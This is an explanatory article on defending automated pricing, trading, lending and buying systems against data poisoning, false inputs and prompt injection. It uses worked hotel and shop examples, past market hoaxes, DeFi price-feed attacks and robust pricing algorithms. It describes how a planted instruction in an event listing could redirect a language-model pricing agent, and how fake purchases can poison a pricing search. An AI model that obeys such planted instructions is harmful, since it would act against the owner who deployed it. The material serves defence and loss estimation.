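# Protecting automated pricing and economic decisions from data poisoning and outside manipulation

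## Automated economic decisions and the inputs outsiders can change

Data poisoning and input manipulation are ways of making software take bad economic decisions without breaking into it. An attacker corrupts the data that the software learns from or acts on, and the software then works as designed, but on false data. The targets are automated decision systems, which set or recommend prices, trades, loans or purchases with little or no human review of each decision. Airlines have used such systems for decades. Newer systems built on language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in tables of numbers but also news stories, product pages and reviews, much of which outsiders write.

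An outsider here is a person or firm that can influence the data a system reads without having authorised access to its code, model or settings. Customers, competitors and anyone with a website are outsiders. Most of them mean no harm, and the owner cannot shut them out because a pricing system needs data from customers and competitors to set prices.

### The decision loop

*Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) divides automated pricing into input data, rules that turn the data into a price, the price itself, and a stage in which the firm monitors the results and adjusts. The same loop, described in slightly more general terms, also fits trading, lending and buying. A model uses incoming data to estimate something that nobody can observe directly, such as how many rooms would sell at $150 or what a pledged asset would fetch. The estimate is then turned into an action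 by a rule or by an agent, which is a language model with access to tools such as an order form or a payment card. People respond to the action, and the system stores their responses as data for the next round.

A shop that buys umbrellas for $10 each might sell 50 a day at $20 or 45 a day at $22. Its daily profit is $500 at the lower price and $540 at the higher, so its pricing rule keeps the higher price. The 45 sales are then added to the data the model uses to estimate tomorrow's demand. A single false record can therefore do more damage than a single bad decision, because it can affect every later estimate that draws on it.

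### Four systems, and how many people use them

A retail pricing model reads past sales, stock levels, competitors' prices and sometimes the weather, estimates how demand will respond to a price change, and picks a price. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the software may either recommend the price to an employee or apply it directly. Some of these systems learn from data, while others follow a fixed rule, such as matching the second-cheapest competitor. Physical shops can use them too. Spann and colleagues describe a chain of gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that changed prices only twice a year because of the labour, until a pricing company proposed electronic shelf labels that software could update.

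Firms do not publicly report whether AI sets their prices, so the evidence on adoption is indirect. In January 2026, economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City used job advertisements as a proxy and found that the share of pricing jobs asking for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024. Firms that were already large in 2010 were much likelier to adopt. The consultancy Deloitte placed the most such advertisements, which suggests that some of these jobs involve work on other firms' prices. Many small firms also report using algorithmic pricing, including 35% of the 517 small US employers that a business advocacy group surveyed in February 2026, according to ColoradoBiz. Many of these may run simple rule-based tools that need no AI staff, which would help reconcile the two findings. Older studies cited by Spann and colleagues point to similar levels of use.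 About a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products were likely using pricing algorithms in a 2016 study, and algorithms priced 34% of the rental units in one dataset by 2019. Pricing by agents is much rarer. McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing* puts it generally under 10% in a November 2025 survey of business-to-business pricing.

A trading agent reads market prices, news and company reports, estimates whether an asset will rise or fall, and sends orders to a broker or exchange. Programs that trade on numerical signals have been common on stock exchanges for decades, but agents built on language models are recent, and an amateur can make one. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes how Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's Claude model how he thought about risk,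 entry signals and position sizes, then gave it a simulated account with $100,000. The account returned about 7% over 30 days, with drops of as much as 22% along the way. The exchanges Polymarket, OKX, Bybit and Kraken have opened interfaces that make it easier for agents to place trades, but the newspaper calls adoption "nascent". Boasts on social media are poor evidence that adoption is further along. One post with 4.7 million views claimed a return of 5,860% in two days before another account debunked it.

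An automated lender accepts an asset as collateral and reads its value from a price feed, a data source that supplies current prices to software (blockchain developers call it an oracle). The lender then lends up to a fixed fraction of that value. If the fraction is 75%, tokens worth $1,000 support a loan of $750, and the program sells the tokens if their price falls too far. If the feed wrongly reports double the price, the same tokens support a loan of $1,500, and a borrower who never repays leaves the lender with collateral worth $1,000. Blockchain lending programs such as Aave and Compound have no loan officer who might notice the error, so this sector, which is small compared with banking, relies on automated prices by design. Banks and mortgage lenders also use automated valuations, but staff often review the larger or more unusual cases, and outsiders can't easily establish how many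 loans go through without that review.

A buying agent takes a request, say a quiet hotel near the station for under $200, then searches, compares offers and pays. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways* distinguishes shop-owned assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, which leave the final approval to the customer, from assistants that work across many shops and may complete the purchase themselves. Even so, a person often still approves the purchase. Users of Meta's assistant Muse can connect Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, and approve the amount of each purchase in the chat. At shops that do not accept Link, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card with a limit set for that purchase, as Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) explains. Approval protects against a wrong amount better than against a wrong choice, because the agent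 has already selected which offers the person will see.

Agents still make few purchases. Stripe recorded about $20 million of agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period a year earlier. The $20 million is a minimum, because the Link wallet accounts for only part of Stripe's agent transactions, as iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) notes. The same article cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents make 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. For the United States, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports a forecast by the research firm eMarketer of $1.44 billion in purchases completed by agents in 2026. Even so, a merchant should not assume that it has no agent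 orders, because the fraud-prevention company Accertify found them at 55% of the retailers it examined, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*.

Much larger published figures cover AI's wider influence on shopping. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that the software company Salesforce predicted AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of Cyber Week sales. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) gives a 91% rise in AI traffic to US retail sites. Adobe counts people who reach a shop through a link from an AI service, and etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) rightly objects that this does not show how often AI handles the whole purchase. False information can also mislead someone who follows a chatbot's link, but that person sees the product and price before paying and may notice the problem.

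### Three kinds of attack

The attacks on these systems differ in where they enter the loop, and the point of entry largely determines the repair.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | How long the effect lasts | What repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | The records from which the model learns | Until the owner retrains or replaces the model, even if no new false records arrive | Find and remove the false records, then retrain, or restore a model that predates them |
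| Input manipulation | What the system reads at the moment of decision; the model stays the same | As long as the system keeps using the false reading | Correct or disconnect the source, run the decision again, undo its results where possible |
| Prompt injection | Text in a language model's input that tries to give it instructions | As long as the text stays within the model's reach, including in any notes the agent saves | Remove the text from the source and from saved notes, then check every action the agent took after reading it |

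Information injection is a form of input manipulation that uses false or slanted content, which the system treats as evidence. Prompt injection can arrive as text on the same web page, but it uses instructions, which the model may treat as commands from its owner. For example, a hotel's software might read event listings to set prices. An invented announcement of a stadium concert would be information injection, and checking the stadium's own calendar would expose it. A genuine announcement with an added line ordering the software to change its prices would be prompt injection. Checking the facts would not help in that case, since every fact in the listing may be true.

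Manipulated inputs can also poison a model's training data, because the results of its decisions may be used to retrain it. Suppose a false listing shows a rival hotel charging $60. Guests can see that the rival has no rooms at that price, so they keep booking at $140. The hotel's records now make it look as if guests ignore a rival charging less than half as much. If the model retrains on those records, it will underestimate real competition long after the false listing is gone. Anyone responding to an input attack should check whether the model has been trained on data from the affected period.

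### Errors and collusion look similar

Automated systems also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. According to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*, the payment network Visa tested 22 AI models as shopping agents, and they failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought a product that did not meet the customer's stated requirements, so a wrong purchase alone is weak evidence of manipulation. A currency conversion error affects whatever transactions pass through it, but an attacker picks the moment when a wrong decision is most profitable and repeats whatever worked. The average error rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to losses under attack.

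Sellers who collude on prices harm their customers and profit themselves, whereas an attack usually harms the owner of the system. Gilbert + Tobin distinguishes collusion from conscious parallelism, in which firms watch each other's public prices and independently settle on similar ones, which is not unlawful in itself.

Their worked example shows how close lawful pricing can come to manipulation. Company B's software always charges $1 less than Company A, and the competitive price is $10. If A charges $10, B charges $9, and each cut by A leads B to cut again. If A charges $15 instead, B charges $14, and both earn more than they would at the competitive price. A has steered B's software using only its own price. As long as A really sells at $15, the data are true, and the matter falls under competition law rather than security. If A posts a price at which it will sell nothing, in order to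 move B's price, it has fed B's system false data, which is input manipulation. B's software has the same weakness in both cases, and B can find it without determining what A intended.

### Taking an inventory of inputs

Defence starts with a list of everything the system reads, including data that reach it through a supplier. For each input, the owner answers five questions.

A list of who can write to an input should include everyone whose behaviour changes its value, as well as those with a login. When a supplier collects rivals' prices, both the supplier and the rivals can change the input.

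The cost of changing an input is what the attacker loses for good, so a deposit refunded after cancellation counts only for the time it is tied up. Fake accounts are often nearly free to create. BetaNews' *AI-driven fake shoppers target Black Friday retailers* (2025) reports that the security company DataDome examined 11 large shopping sites and judged 64% of them open to mass creation of fake accounts, while 73% accepted disposable email addresses. DataDome sells protection against bots and the sample is small, but owners can run the same check on their own sites in an afternoon.

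The owner can measure how strongly a decision responds to an input by replaying a normal day on an offline copy of the system, changing that one input, and recording how far the decision moves. Small design choices matter a lot. Suppose five rivals charge $130, $140, $150, $160 and $170, and a hotel that normally charges $150 passes on half of any percentage change in their typical price. A false listing then shows the most expensive rival at $60. If the software uses the average, the typical price drops from $150 to $128 and the hotel cuts its price by $11. If it uses the median, the middle value, the typical price drops to $140 and the cut is $5, and it would still be $5 if the false listing showed $1.

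The test should also account for rivals' responses. If two hotels each match half of the other's price changes, a lasting 6% cut by one will grow to 8% as they respond to each other.

How soon does it respond? Some inputs change the next decision within seconds, and others have no effect until the model retrains.

The owner may be able to reverse an automated decision but not its consequences. A wrong price on a website takes seconds to correct, but a confirmed booking at that price is usually a contract. A blockchain lender generally cannot recall money once the transfer is final.

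### The inventory for one hotel

An imaginary hotel has 100 rooms and a usual price of $150. Its software resets prices every hour. It raises a date's price by 4% for every ten bookings above the normal number for that date. It also passes on half of any percentage change in the median price of five rivals. Every morning a language model reads local news and event listings and scores expected demand from 0 to 3, and each point adds 10% to the price. The demand model retrains once a month on past bookings. Bookings take up two rows in the inventory of inputs because they affect both the hourly price changes and the monthly retraining.

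| Input | Who can write to it | What writing costs | How strongly the price responds | How soon | Can the hotel reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings, as a sign of current demand | Anyone who can reserve a room, directly or through a travel site | Almost nothing with free cancellation; the room price without it | $6 for every ten extra bookings | Within an hour | The price, yes; guests who saw it and went elsewhere, no |
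| Bookings, as training records | The same people | The same, repeated over weeks | Unknown until the hotel retrains a test copy with altered records | At the monthly retraining | Only by removing the records and retraining, or restoring an older model |
| Rivals' prices | The rivals, the travel sites that list them, the supplier that collects the data | For a rival with rooms on sale, the income lost on bookings at that price; for a false listing, very little | $7.50 for a 10% change in the median | Within an hour | The price, yes; rooms already sold too cheaply, rarely |
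| Event news | Anyone who can publish on a page that the software reads | Nothing on an open events site; far more effort at a newspaper | $15 a point, up to $45; with prompt injection, whatever the agent has permission to do | The next morning | The price, yes; the hotel can refund overcharged guests but not recover lost ones |

Event news needs attention first because it has the largest known effect on the price, outsiders can add to it for free, and the language model that reads it is the only part of this system open to prompt injection. It affects the price slowly, so an employee could review the day's scores before they take effect. Each booking moves the price very little, but it does so within the hour, and a false booking looks like a real one until someone cancels it or fails to arrive. The hotel also can't treat every automated booking as suspect. Inc. Russia reports that travel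 accounted for more than 40% of agent spending through Link in one week of November 2026, so some of the software that books the hotel's rooms is acting for guests who intend to come.

The hotel can work out the hourly effects in the table from its own pricing rules, but it has no figure for how false bookings would affect the model after retraining. It should run a test to fill in that empty cell rather than guess.

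## Estimating the loss before an attack is corrected

The hotel's inventory of inputs shows how much a false reading would change its price. The hotel's loss also depends on how many rooms it sells before somebody fixes the price, so the owner needs to estimate how long the wrong price would last as well as how wrong it would be.

### Correction time and the cap on losses

Correction time runs from the first manipulated decision until the system stops making such decisions, and it has three stages. Detection lasts until a person or a program notices that something is wrong. The human decision follows, in which someone with the authority to act judges whether the warning is real and chooses what to do. Shutdown is the time needed to carry out that choice, for example to withdraw a price from every website that displays it.

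*Correction time = detection + human decision + shutdown*

Correction time is measured from the first wrong decision, not the first alarm. If the alarm comes 55 minutes after that decision and staff take five minutes to correct the problem, the correction time is an hour.

*Loss before correction = loss per minute × correction time, or the cap, whichever is smaller*

The cap is the most the system can lose before it runs out of stock or money. For a shop, it is the number of units in stock times the loss on each. For a lender, it is the money available to borrow, and for a trading agent, it is the capital in the account. A hard limit, meaning a bound that ordinary code enforces outside the model, can lower the cap.

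Dividing the cap by the loss per minute gives the number of minutes until the loss reaches the cap. If the owner corrects the system after that point, the extra delay does not increase the loss.

An owner can time all three parts of the correction in a drill. A drill on a Tuesday morning, when everyone is at their desks, will give too short a time, because an attacker can choose to strike on a Sunday night. The estimate should use the correction time for the operating hours when the response is slowest.

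### A shop that sells too cheaply

A shop's software reads a false competitor price and offers a product for $30 less than it should. Buyers take 40 units a minute, so the shop loses $1,200 a minute. Its staff need 30 minutes to stop the sales: 20 to notice, seven to decide and three to withdraw the price. In that time the shop would sell 1,200 units, but it has only 600, so it runs out after 15 minutes and loses $18,000.

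Suppose the shop then pays for better monitoring, which cuts detection from 20 minutes to 14. The correction time drops to 24 minutes, but the stock still runs out after 15, so the shop saves nothing. Capping sales at 100 units for any unconfirmed price works much better, even if the staff are no faster.

| Defence | Correction time | Units sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 600 | $18,000 |
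| Detection six minutes faster | 24 minutes | 600 | $18,000 |
| Detection 20 minutes faster | 10 minutes | 400 | $12,000 |
| Cap of 100 units per unconfirmed price | 30 minutes | 100 | $3,000 |

The cap also changes the attacker's calculation. An attack for profit pays if

*gain > cost of the false data + expected penalty*

where the expected penalty is the chance of being punished times the size of the punishment. Assume that the attacker buys every cheap unit, resells it at the full price and spends $4,000 on the false data. Without a cap, the attack earns $14,000 before any penalty. A 10% chance of a $50,000 fine would reduce that to $9,000, which is still worth having. With the cap, the attacker spends $4,000 to gain $3,000. To get the same result through speed alone, the shop would have to stop the sales within three minutes and 20 seconds.

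The cap would also stop a genuine promotion after 100 units until an employee confirmed the price. It can fail if the attacker can reuse the same false accounts, because two false prices would then bring in $6,000 while the attacker still spent only $4,000. The shop should therefore apply the cap to the total units sold at all unconfirmed prices.

### Three false reports that moved markets

Real attacks rarely cause losses at a steady rate. On 25 August 2000, a false press release announced that Emulex, a Californian maker of network equipment, was under investigation, had lost its chief executive and would report a loss instead of a profit. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), the distributor Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 am, and a news service ran a headline based on it at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares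 were traded and the price fell by almost $61. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false.

The false release had therefore been public for 43 minutes before the crash began. Just before the headline, the share price was $103, about $10 below the previous day's close, according to a case study published by the Page Society (2002), an association of public-relations executives. Few news services paid attention to the drop, because the stock often moved that much. It was early morning in California, and the company's executives were only beginning to arrive at work. No one, including Internet Wire, had asked Emulex whether the release was real.

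The chief executive heard the news when the price was $68, between 10:20 and 10:26 in the case study's chronology. Detection had taken most of the hour, but once he telephoned Nasdaq, the halt followed within three to nine minutes. A phone call to the company before 10:13 could have prevented nearly all of the damage. By 10:25, more than half of the fall had already happened.

The second case was much faster. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The best minute-by-minute timing comes from trading charts in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, by a blogger, Brown. The tweet appeared at 1:07 pm and selling began about two minutes later. Futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 16 points in two to three minutes and recovered fully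 within six minutes of the tweet. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, quotes an observer who pointed out that the tweet broke AP style, for example by writing "Barack Obama" where AP would write "President Obama" or "Obama". A careful reader could have noticed this in seconds, but the whole fall took only a few minutes.

The false tariff report of 7 April 2025 may not have been an attack. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) traces it to a television interview at about 8:30 am, in which a White House adviser gave a noncommittal answer about a 90-day pause in tariffs. Shares began to rise at 10:09, but the earliest post Czopek found, from an account with fewer than 700 followers, appeared at 10:11, so the claim was probably already circulating elsewhere. An account with 850,000 followers repeated it at 10:13. *How a false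 X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar* (GBH, 2025) recounts that traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange by then. The television channel CNBC and the news agency Reuters repeated the claim afterwards.

In this case, the website ForexLive warned at 10:14 that the source was unclear, five minutes after prices began to rise, but a CNBC reporter did not broadcast the White House's denial until 10:33. Of the 24 minutes between the start of the rise and the denial, 19 came after the warning. Better alarms would not have shortened those 19 minutes, but a rule that stops trading on unconfirmed news can take effect before the news is confirmed or denied.

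The people who run the larger account said they trusted the claim because they had seen it in another post and took the market's movement as a sign that it was true. A trading system makes the same mistake if it counts a price change as independent support for the report that caused the change.

| Event | Time from false report to impact | Time to correction | Change in market value | Realised losses |
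|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 43 minutes to the headline that started the crash | 59 minutes from the release, 16 from the headline | Fell $2.2 billion | $110 million, according to the SEC |
| AP tweet, 2013 | About two minutes | Prices recovered within six minutes | Fell about $136 billion to $140 billion | Total unknown |
| Tariff report, 2025 | Unknown, because prices rose before the first post found | 24 minutes from the start of the rise to the broadcast denial | Swung by $2 trillion to $4 trillion | Total unknown |

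### Market value, realised losses and the attacker's gain

The largest numbers in the table are poor measures of harm. Market value is the latest share price times the number of shares outstanding, and most of those shares did not change owners during the crash. Emulex lost $2.2 billion in market value when its price fell by $61 a share, which implies about 36 million shares. The 2.3 million that traded were therefore roughly 6% of the company, or less if some changed hands more than once. The price closed at $105.75, slightly above its level just before the headline, so shareholders who held on to their shares had recovered by the end of the day.

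A realised loss is the difference between the price someone sold at and the price they could have had without the false report. The SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million, which is 5% of the fall in market value. That is about $48 for each share traded, or an average sale price of about $58 if the closing price was fair. The figure is plausible, since the price fell from $104 to $43. Page Society cites an earlier estimate of nearly $50 million, but the SEC's figure deserves more weight because it came after a criminal investigation. Buyers during the crash, including the man who wrote the false press release, gained much of what the sellers lost.

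Mark Jakob, a former employee of Internet Wire, had bet on a fall in Emulex's share price and was losing over $97,000. He closed that bet during the crash at a profit of more than $54,000. Minutes later he bought 3,500 shares, which he sold the following Monday for a further profit of more than $186,000. Investors lost more than 450 times his total profit of about $241,000. An owner who assumes that an attack will do no more harm than the attacker gains from it could underestimate the loss by a similar factor.

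His costs were tiny because he sent the release by email from a college computer. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records that a court ordered him to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and to pay a penalty of $102,642. The scheme had left him about $338,000 better off than doing nothing. Counting only money, he could have expected a profit if his chance of being caught were below about 74%. He was also sentenced to 44 months in prison, which was by far the larger deterrent, though prison deters only attackers whom the police can find.

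Jakob's gain came from his own trades, not from the systems or people he deceived. A firm can therefore limit its own losses without making such an attack unprofitable, because the attacker may still profit from everyone else who believes the report. Some attackers do not want money. The Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributes the AP tweet to a member of a group that publicly claimed to support the Syrian government. A cap on losses would not discourage such a group, but it would still protect the firm's money.

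The AP tweet had almost no lasting effect on market value. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) reports a brief fall of about $140 billion, but the S&P 500 finished the day 1.04% higher. Still, people who traded during those few minutes made real gains and losses. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, measured part of these on the Toronto Stock Exchange. They studied firms that post standing offers to buy and sell, which can lose money if someone accepts an outdated offer after news arrives. Brokers with faster clients cancelled outdated offers sooner, so slower firms took the bad trades instead. The faster brokers also posted new offers sooner once prices had moved. Their profits from standing offers rose by 79 cents a second relative to slower brokers, an amount comparable to what an average firm normally earned from this business.

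The loss from the false tariff report is harder to estimate. News headlines in Czopek's list of sources put the market swing at $2 trillion, $2.4 trillion and $4 trillion, perhaps because some counted only the rise and others added the fall that followed. Two days later the government did announce a 90-day delay of some tariffs for every country except China, so someone who bought on the false report may have lost money by selling at the denial but gained by waiting two days. A system's owner can estimate their own loss by adding the money lost on completed trades to the likely cost of closing any positions the system still holds.

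### The part that automated traders played

Human readers alone could have caused the Emulex crash. Page Society's account describes investors who believed the release because they saw it on news services they trusted, and it does not estimate how many orders came from trading programs.

There is better evidence of automatic selling in 2013. Carrier Management attributes part of the fall to stop-loss orders, which sell a holding once its price drops to a set level. Trading firms also withdrew their offers to buy, so each sale pushed the price down further. Both reactions depend on the price and would have happened even if no program had read the tweet. Programs that could read news did exist. Fortune's *Tweet retreat* (2013) notes that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold their articles in a form that computers could process. Programs could therefore have traded on the tweet's text, but this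 does not show how much they did.

For the tariff report, Czopek's reconstruction covers social media accounts, trading desks and television presenters. It does not separate automated buying from human buying.

A simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives some idea of how language models would change the timing. The researchers first recorded how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded after a false headline. When shown the Emulex release, adapted to other companies, all three sold their whole holding every time. The researchers then put agents that followed these recorded decisions into a simulated market for one stock. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, on its own schedule.

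In simulations with 400 agents, one false headline caused a crash in every run, and prices fell by about 9.6% on average. All the orders arrived within four minutes, so a person who needed five minutes to react would have been too late. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, which was also falling. An automatic freeze that did not wait for a language model reduced the average fall to 1.1%. The comparison of speeds matters more than the number of agents, because the simulated stock was thinly traded and it would take many more agents to move a large company's shares this far.

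### Attacks that finish in a single transaction

On a blockchain, the whole loss can occur in one step. Decentralised finance consists of lending and trading programs called smart contracts, which hold customers' money and move it according to their code. A blockchain transaction may contain many operations, and either all of them take effect or none do. An attacker can therefore borrow a large sum, distort a price, take out money at the false price and repay the loan in a single transaction. The victim has no time to react, so the loss depends only on the cap.

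*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) examined 181 incidents on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains between April 2018 and April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. In 103 attacks, or 56%, the attacker first published a smart contract containing the attack and used it only later. In the others, the attacker either needed no such contract or published and used it in the same transaction.

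The researchers call the gap between publishing the contract and the first harmful transaction the "rescue time frame". It measures how long the attacker's code was publicly visible before any loss, not how long anyone took to rescue the money, as the name might suggest. It therefore ends when correction time begins. The period from the first harmful transaction to the last is the incident time frame.

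The average rescue time frame was about one hour for attacks that exploited only a flaw in a program's financial design, a group that includes many forms of price manipulation. The longest in this group was 26.5 hours, and a few such long time frames probably raised the average well above the typical case. Across all types of attack, the longest rescue time frame was about 25 days.

Defenders rarely reacted quickly. According to Zhou and colleagues, 87 of the victims had an emergency pause, which lets an operator stop the program. Only 51 of them used it within 48 hours, including one within the first hour and another 24 between one and six hours. A pause that depends on somebody noticing the theft may protect the remaining money, but it would usually come too late to stop an attack that ends within minutes.

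To use the rescue time frame, a defender would need software that reads each new contract and recognises an attack before it starts. The researchers knew of no tool that did this in time, but they tested a simple substitute that compares new code with the code of earlier attacks. Exact matches would have identified 23 of the 155 attack contracts in their data, and matches of at least 80% would have identified 50. An attacker could evade the comparison by adding useless code. In at least 18 incidents, attackers sent their transactions through a private channel to the computers that assemble the blockchain, so defenders could not see them until they took effect.

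Zhou and colleagues also used a statistical model to relate defences to losses. Victims that reacted faster and disclosed the incident suffered less harm, but they found no strong evidence that preventive defences helped. The preventive defences in the model were security audits and the mere existence of an emergency pause. Neither limits how much a program can pay out, so the model did not compare speed with prior limits on payouts. The sample was also small.

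These timings all come from attacks up to April 2022, and thieves were still exploiting false price feeds in 2026. A lender should treat the 56% as a historical figure and measure the timing of recent attacks on its own blockchain before relying on any gap.

### When faster detection helps

The owner should compare the fastest staff can realistically correct the attack with how long the loss takes to reach the cap. If staff can finish first, each minute they save avoids the full loss per minute.

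The hotel is in this position. A false listing for one rival cuts the hotel's price by $5. If the hotel sells two rooms an hour for the affected date and an employee finds the error after 12 hours, it has lost $120. The loss would reach its $500 cap after 50 hours, when all 100 rooms had been sold. Finding the error an hour sooner saves only $10, so a daily check is probably enough.

Detection is most valuable before the expensive part of an attack begins, such as during the 43 minutes before the Emulex headline or the hour that an attack contract may sit unused on a blockchain. An owner can use that time only by checking sources or watching for preparations, because an alarm triggered by losses would not have gone off yet.

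When a single decision can commit all the money, an alarm comes too late, and only a limit set in advance can reduce the loss. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a trading agent with $20,000 to spend and found that each false news item led it to commit about $16,000. If the share price then fell 5%, the agent would lose $800. If it could commit no more than $2,000 on unconfirmed news, the same fall would cost it $100, however long its owner took to notice.

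A limit can also make faster detection useful again. Suppose the shop replaces its cap of 100 units with a rule that it sells no more than five units a minute at an unconfirmed price. It then loses $150 a minute, and its stock lasts two hours. With a correction time of 30 minutes, the shop loses $4,500, so an attack costing $4,000 is still slightly profitable. The monitoring that saved nothing before now cuts the loss to $3,600, which makes the attack unprofitable.

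## Poisoned training data and fake demand in pricing models

The shop that sold too cheaply could end its losses by withdrawing one price, but a poisoned model keeps producing wrong prices until its owner repairs it. The harm depends heavily on how the model learns. With some methods, a single false record can distort every later price, while other methods average it with thousands of genuine records, which limits its effect.

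### One false answer in a search for the right price

Suppose every buyer would pay up to 0.70 for a product, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the seller does not know this. The seller makes an offer to one buyer at a time and sees only whether that buyer purchases. The seller can find the value quickly by halving the range of possible values with each offer. If the seller offers 0.50, the buyer purchases, and the range shrinks to 0.50–1. The next buyer refuses at 0.75, which leaves 0.50–0.75. Ten offers narrow the range to a width of about 0.001.

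Suppose an attacker makes a fake purchase at 0.75. The range becomes 0.75–1, every later price is above 0.75, and no real buyer purchases again. The refusals don't expose the mistake, because each one only lowers the top of the range, just as it would if the true value were slightly above 0.75.

A withheld purchase does less damage. If a buyer refuses at 0.50, the range becomes 0–0.50, and the seller charges 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, approaching 0.50. In the long run, the seller loses 0.20 on each sale, or 29% of the attainable price of 0.70. Early losses are larger, at 64% when the price is 0.25.

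In *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020) trace this weakness to the search permanently discarding every value that conflicts with an answer, which is also what makes it fast. One wrong answer can therefore discard the true value, and later yes-or-no answers contain too little information to recover it easily.

### Rechecking earlier conclusions

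Researchers measure the damage as regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the right price would have earned from the start.

*Regret = number of offers × true value − revenue earned*

In the example, the right price brings in 700 over 1,000 offers. The fake purchase costs the seller nearly all of that, and the withheld purchase costs about 200. The corruption budget, C, is the largest number of false observations a learning method is designed to withstand, and it is zero for plain halving.

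Krishnamurthy and colleagues published the first method of this kind that tolerates deliberately false answers. It discards a possible value only after that value has conflicted with more than C answers. The drawback is that their bound on regret multiplies C by a factor that grows with the number of offers. Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing*, removed that multiplication for a simpler market, using a search that can go backwards:

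1. Before halving a range, the seller makes an offer at each end. A genuine buyer should purchase at the lower end and refuse at the upper end.
2. If either answer is wrong, the seller returns to the previous, wider range. Otherwise the seller tries the midpoint and halves the range as usual.
3. Once the range is no wider than 1 divided by the total number of offers, the seller stops halving but keeps testing both ends.
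4. After the range has passed C + 1 of these final tests, the seller charges its lower end from then on.

C + 1 tests are enough because a wrong range fails any test whose answers are all honest. An attacker has to falsify at least one answer in each test that the wrong range passes, so C false answers can get it through at most C tests.

In the example, the fake purchase at 0.75 again moves the range to 0.75–1. The seller then makes offers at 0.75 and 1, a real buyer refuses at 0.75, and the range goes back to 0.50–1. After testing 0.50 and 1, the seller tries 0.75 again, gets an honest refusal, and narrows the range to 0.50–0.75. The attack wastes five offers instead of ruining all later offers.

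A seller who doesn't know C can't tell when the range has passed enough tests, so the method mostly charges the lower end and tests the upper end at random, less often the longer the range survives. A purchase at the upper end suggests that the price is too low, so the search backtracks. Testing less often is safe because if a range survives for a long time, either it is correct or the attacker has had to use up many false answers.

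| What the seller knows | How fast regret can grow, with T offers | Size of the T term for a million offers |
|---|---|---|
| C | C + log T | 20 |
| Not C | C + log² T | 400 |

Here log T is the number of times T can be halved before it reaches 1. The bounds leave out constant multipliers, which matter to a real seller. When C is known, the constants in the proofs of Kalupahana and colleagues give a limit of about 5 log T + 19C + 3. With a million offers and ten false answers, this limit is 293, or 0.04% of the attainable 700,000. When C is unknown, the same calculation gives a limit of about 11,200, or 1.6%, with 95% probability.

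Small sellers get much less from these guarantees. With 1,000 offers and ten false answers, the limit on losses for a known C is 243, more than a third of the attainable revenue. For an unknown C, the limit exceeds the entire attainable revenue, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and actual losses could be far lower, but the paper contains only proofs and no trials with sales data.

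The paper shows that every search method without random choices can suffer a loss proportional to C, the number of false answers an attacker can give. It compares a market where buyers would pay 1/3 with one where they would pay 2/3. The attacker can make the second market look exactly like the first for C offers, and any price the seller picks in that time is badly wrong for one of them.

### Where real shops differ

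The proof assumes that all buyers place the same fixed value on the product and that the seller has unlimited stock. The hotel with 100 rooms violates both assumptions. Its guests value a room differently, so a refusal at the lower end of the range may come from an honest person with less money, and the method would keep backtracking even without an attacker. Its stock is limited, so a fake booking may also keep a real guest out of a room.

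Differences between buyers slow down learning even without an attack. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite earlier results for the slowest possible growth in regret over T offers. Regret grows with log log T if the value is fixed, with the square root of T if values vary at random around a stable pattern, and with T to the power of 2/3 if they change arbitrarily. For a million offers, these rates give about 4, 1,000 and 10,000 before constants. A shop with varied customers therefore has a lot of ordinary error that can mask an attack.

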